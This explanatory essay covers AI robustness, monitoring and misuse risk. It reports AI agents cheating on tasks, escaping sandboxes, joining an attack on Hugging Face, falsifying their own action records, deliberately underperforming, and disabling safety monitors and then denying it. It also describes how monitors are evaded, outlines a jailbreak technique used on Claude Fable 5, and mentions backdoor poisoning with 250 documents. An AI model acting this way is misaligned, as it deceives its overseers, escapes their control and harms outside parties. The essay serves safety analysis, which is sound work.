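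Robustness to other agents' messages might have limited the attack. One agent stopped because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. This resembles prompt injection, since text from an unauthorised source changed what the agent did. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training could keep agents from joining an attack, but it wouldn't stop the first agent from cheating. To address the cheating, OpenAI is adding graders that examine how an agent did a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

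The safeguards in OpenAI's public products might also have helped. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

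### Can monitors catch it?

Monitoring a model for misaligned behaviour differs from monitoring users for misuse, because the thing to detect is the model's own conduct. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on the tests involved in the incident. It has since expanded the system, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes in stages:

1. Probes scan the model's internal activations for worrying patterns. Because they may miss unfamiliar ones, the system also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
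2. Another model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent examines the full history if the case still looks serious.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the July incident to improve the monitors.

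A real escape in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a network configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring gave people a chance to end the escape early, though it did not prevent it.

But monitors need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

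Monitors also rely on the model's reasoning to reveal its intent. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating did not stop most of the cheating, but taught the model to keep its intent out of its reasoning. Adversarial training can therefore undermine monitoring if developers train the model against the monitor. The September guidelines say automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not reward reasoning for looking innocent.

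Even without such training, reasoning may become less useful to monitors as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

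OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade. But the company's standard monitorability tests also showed a decline, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor detected half as much of it. Astra's better results on other alignment tests make that explanation less likely, though test awareness could have affected those results too.

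Some researchers worry more about later models. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which reuses the same layers to do more computation internally. Fortune (2026) reports that experts fear other companies will take this further, until people can't read models' reasoning at all. Agents may also interfere with monitors directly. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their monitoring during coding jobs, and one then denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

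### Containment and several layers

Containment limits what a system can reach, whatever its goals are. Its main tool is the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. A perfect sandbox would stop an agent from attacking other companies even if all its training had failed and nobody was watching, but real sandboxes have flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can find those too. In July, the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody had known about.

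OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the incident showed that developers "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. The company now organises its protections around four layers, and its account discusses sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. During training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, an adversarial test of the sandbox rather than the model. Once people use a model for real work, it needs access to files and websites, so alignment and system-level controls matter more.

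In the July incident, adversarial training against other agents' messages could have kept some agents out of the attack. Monitoring could have alerted people more than a day before the breach, and better isolation could have prevented the agents from communicating. But these protections can fail together, because an agent skilled enough at hacking to escape a sandbox may also be able to falsify the records that monitors use.

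People also need to be able to stop a system once they detect a problem. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. In the September escape, detection and the start of human review took about 18 minutes, so faster detection would save more time than halting output faster.

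Developers sometimes decide that the layers are not good enough. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it named in November as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

All these measures assume that people can recognise unacceptable behaviour. In an essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Robustness would keep such a system doing what its developers intended, but people might no longer be able to judge its decisions well enough to correct them. OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and the first threshold would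 depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

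## How should robustness results count in decisions about risk?

An attack success rate should count as one factor in an estimate of risk, and often not the largest. Two models with the same rate can pose very different dangers, depending on who attacks them and what the attackers gain if they succeed. The right response to a high rate may be to make the model more robust, to control more tightly who can use the model, or to do nothing.

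### From a success rate to a risk

A simple estimate of the harm that misuse of a model adds each year is

added harm = N × s × u × H

Here N is the number of people who seriously try to misuse the model, and s is the share of them who get the help they want. The uplift, u, is how much that help raises each recipient's chance of causing the harm, compared with using the other means available. H is the average size of the harm if they cause it. Robustness tests provide evidence only about s.

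The table compares two imaginary models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get help (s) | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of causing the harm without the model | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of causing the harm with its help | 1.01% | 3% |
| Extra attacks expected per year | 0.06 | 1 |
| Harm per attack (H) | $10 million | $10 million |
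| Added harm per year | $0.6 million | $10 million |

Model A is easy to jailbreak but mostly repeats what is in textbooks. Model B resists 95% of attackers but gives the rest expert help. Attackers succeed 12 times less often against model B than against model A, yet model B adds about 17 times as much harm overall. To bring model B's risk down to model A's, its developer would need to cut the attackers' success rate from 5% to 0.3%.

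Even s depends on how persistent attackers are, so it can differ from the rate that a test reports. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker adapted. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the attack success rate from 88%. A risk estimate should therefore use results from tests with the settings that the public will have and attackers who keep trying.

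### Evidence on uplift from a biology trial

Uplift is harder to measure than a success rate, because someone has to observe what people can do with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers could not have reduced the measured uplift.

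Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without access (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

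Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also larger among those with the models. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

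For the core tasks, the pooled estimate was that success was 1.32 times as likely with the models, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without the models, the uplift u is roughly 2 percentage points, though anything from −2 to +9 would be consistent with the data. These figures describe success in a laboratory that the researchers had already equipped, on tasks they had separated and partly simplified. Someone planning an attack would also have to obtain materials and combine the steps.

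The trial doesn't settle the question for 2026 models. Participants struggled most where the models gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. Many participants also used the models poorly. For example, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Users will probably become more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also studied novices, so the result provides little evidence about trained biologists.

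The study shows why developers shouldn't infer uplift from test scores. The models used did very well on written biology questions, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks. A jailbreak that got every answer from those models might have helped a novice much less than we would expect from their scores.

### Does preventing misuse require robust models?

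Researchers who accept that risk has several factors still disagree about which one developers should work on. Aidan O'Gara has argued that more robust models would do a lot to prevent catastrophic misuse, since training a model to refuse is little use if attackers can jailbreak it. Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could manage misuse of a model it hosts on its own servers without making the model much more robust. He was writing when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current.

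For biological weapons, Greenblatt would remove the relevant biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate model to users who need that biology. Those users would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several different monitors would then score each request, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and would report suspected terrorists to the police.

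The monitors could miss most requests and still work. Suppose a terrorist needs 100 answers and the monitors catch each request with a probability of only 5%, while sending 0.1% of harmless requests to the experts. The chance of catching the terrorist before they finish is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, but now repetition works against the attacker. The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. The chance of catching them falls to 79% if they need 30 answers and to 40% if they need 10. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, though he thinks this unlikely. The formula also treats each request as a separate chance to catch the attacker, but someone who finds a disguise the monitors never recognise can use it 100 times.

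O'Gara answered that automated monitors need robustness too, and that the plan becomes more expensive or less effective without it. The alternative would be to have people read everything. He calculated that for a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests, a reviewer who earns $10 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each request would cost $12.50.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of each position. Greenblatt's 5% looks like a modest target, since Google DeepMind's preferred probe caught 58% of malicious requests that another model had rewritten as stories. However, the probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, seven times his limit for false alarms. The experiments with filtered training data support his first step, at least in small models. But his plan relies on bans, which fail if attackers can return under identities that the provider can't connect. The provider can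 then hope to catch only some of them, as the tests of monitoring across accounts found.

O'Gara's concern also still applies to the best-protected services. FAR.AI's 1,500 ready-made attacks produced no universal jailbreak for two leading models, so safeguards have improved a lot. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a finding by the security company Gray Swan that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. That is a reason both to make the safeguards more robust and to use bans to stop people from applying sustained pressure.

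Greenblatt's analysis of cybercrime is more dated. He assumed that models would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper, so a company might tolerate up to about 100,000 criminal requests before the damage reached $100 million. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. One unknown flaw in widely used software could be worth more to a criminal than thousands of routine answers, so companies can't rely on monitors having many chances to catch the criminal.

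Greenblatt says his plan offers no help with open models, and robust refusals offer little more.

### Can system design replace robustness?

A third position is that many organisations should change the system around the model instead. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most real applications may not immediately need robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because measures that don't use machine learning can prevent them more cheaply.

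In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Raff and colleagues support this with a model of costs. Suppose an ordinary model is correct on a share A of normal inputs and fails on every attack. A robust model does equally well on attacks and normal inputs, but its accuracy is lower by z. Attacks make up a share p of all inputs. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

z = p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and one in every hundred inputs is an attack, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training.

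The answer changes completely if successful attacks are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes. If an attack costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model would remain worthwhile until it lowered accuracy by almost 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much and recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into many other products.

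The preprint's best examples are cases where a simple check makes the attack pointless. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registering in person and signing invoices with a cryptographic key would have stopped much of this, however easy the face recogniser was to fool. By contrast, when attackers found how to make malicious files look harmless to an antivirus product, a more robust model was one of the few remedies, according to the preprint, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

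Recent experience with agents mostly supports this approach. A fixed minimum price would have protected the vending machine that GPT-Red attacked, and CaMeL, which separates plans from untrusted text, stopped nearly all the injections that worked on the same models without it. Other parts of the argument need revising. The preprint called poisoning attacks unrealistic, partly because they might require changes to a lot of data, but Souly and colleagues have since planted simple backdoors with 250 documents. System design also helps less when the answer itself is dangerous, because controls on an agent's actions, such as payment limits and permission checks, can't stop a reader from using instructions they have already read.

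### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide within days how much a reported jailbreak mattered. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the government's response. According to *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express roundup of reporting from several outlets, Amazon warned senior officials on the Thursday. Officials reportedly spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, without having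 heard of any national security threat.

On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

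The administration and Anthropic disagreed about what the bypass meant. The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Financial Express, officials also suspected that a group linked to China might already have used the same method, but it's unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this suspicion and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

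In its main defence, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the attack succeeded but gave attackers no uplift, because they could already get the same help from other models.

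Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and the chief executive of Luta Security, largely agreed after reading Amazon's paper. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary by thezvi that is hostile to the government's order, quotes her account. She said the researchers used code with published flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris said this should never have led to export controls.

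The evidence favours Anthropic's view of the reported attack, but it does not show whether the same request would make Fable 5 reveal a difficult, unknown flaw. The tests used published and planted flaws, which weaker models can often find too. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, though the company had an obvious interest in the answer. Officials who knew only that a bypass worked had some reason for caution. They would have learned more from a comparison with other available models than from the bypass alone, and they could have asked for one before deciding.

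The suspension also had a cost, because companies that used the models to find and repair their own flaws lost access to them.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms. Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and uses four scores:

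1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix it soon.

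Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Doing the same today would give a capability gain of zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. An attack success rate would not distinguish the two cases, because the model does the same thing in both.

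In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The scale scores four qualities from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain limits the final rating, so a jailbreak that is public and easy to use still rates low if it adds no capability. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

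Adding scores is consistent with a risk formula that multiplies its factors if each extra point stands for a constant multiple. If a point meant a tenfold increase, for example, scores of 2 and 3 would represent 10² and 10³, and their sum, 5, would represent the product, 10⁵. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, but assessors have no measurements to show that a point stands for the same multiple on every axis.

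The moving baseline is a more serious problem. If two developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers could use the other one, so both jailbreaks score zero. Yet the public would be safer if both developers fixed their models. The scale is therefore useful for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but a poor guide to whether an industry's safeguards are adequate. It also does not account for the number of attackers, and neither version covers biology, where a developer would have to judge uplift from much scarcer evidence.

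### Restricted access, safety cases and the EU Code

A severity score helps after someone has found a jailbreak, but before release a developer needs a way to decide whether its safeguards are good enough or whether it should offer the model to fewer people.

Restricted access reduces N, the number of people who can try. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes sense when a model's abilities are rare and its robustness is uncertain, because a security company can use the model for work that a public classifier would have to block. But an approved user can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, so developers still need to monitor use. Developers also can't reliably verify who is using a model, as Anthropic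 found when it could not separate foreign users from Americans. And someone has to decide which defenders deserve access, and when the danger has fallen enough to admit everyone else.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Greenblatt's plan could serve as an outline for one. It would claim that a terrorist is very unlikely to get enough help, based on the premises that they need at least 100 answers, that monitors catch at least 5% of their requests, and that they can't return under another name. Greenblatt also proposes a test in which teams of biologists and jailbreaking experts try to make about 50 varied requests without being very likely to get caught.

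Setting out the argument this way shows where a robustness result fits and which premise would do the most damage if wrong. Red-teaming can test the second premise, but it can't establish the first, which depends on how people actually make weapons. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues could help, though they are slow and models change before the results appear. A safety case also needs a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer, and agreement on how much confidence is enough. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which would at least let outsiders test the evidence before release.

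The EU's Code of Practice makes risk assessment part of a regular procedure. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code, has a developer identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Many companies already have such frameworks. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these set capability thresholds and require additional safeguards before the release of a model that could enable serious harm. Unlike a severity score, this approach makes developers consider a hazard before anyone has exploited it. The Code applies it to loss of control as well as misuse.

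A capability threshold shows when safeguards are necessary, but not how robust they have to be. In principle, a regulator could work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate, T:

s ≤ T / (N × u × H)

With the invented numbers for model B and a limit of $1 million a year, the highest acceptable success rate for attackers is 0.5%. But that figure depends on u, the estimated uplift. If u could be anywhere from half a percentage point to nine points, the highest acceptable rate could be anywhere from 2% down to 0.1%. Better robustness tests would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about what people can do with the model's answers.
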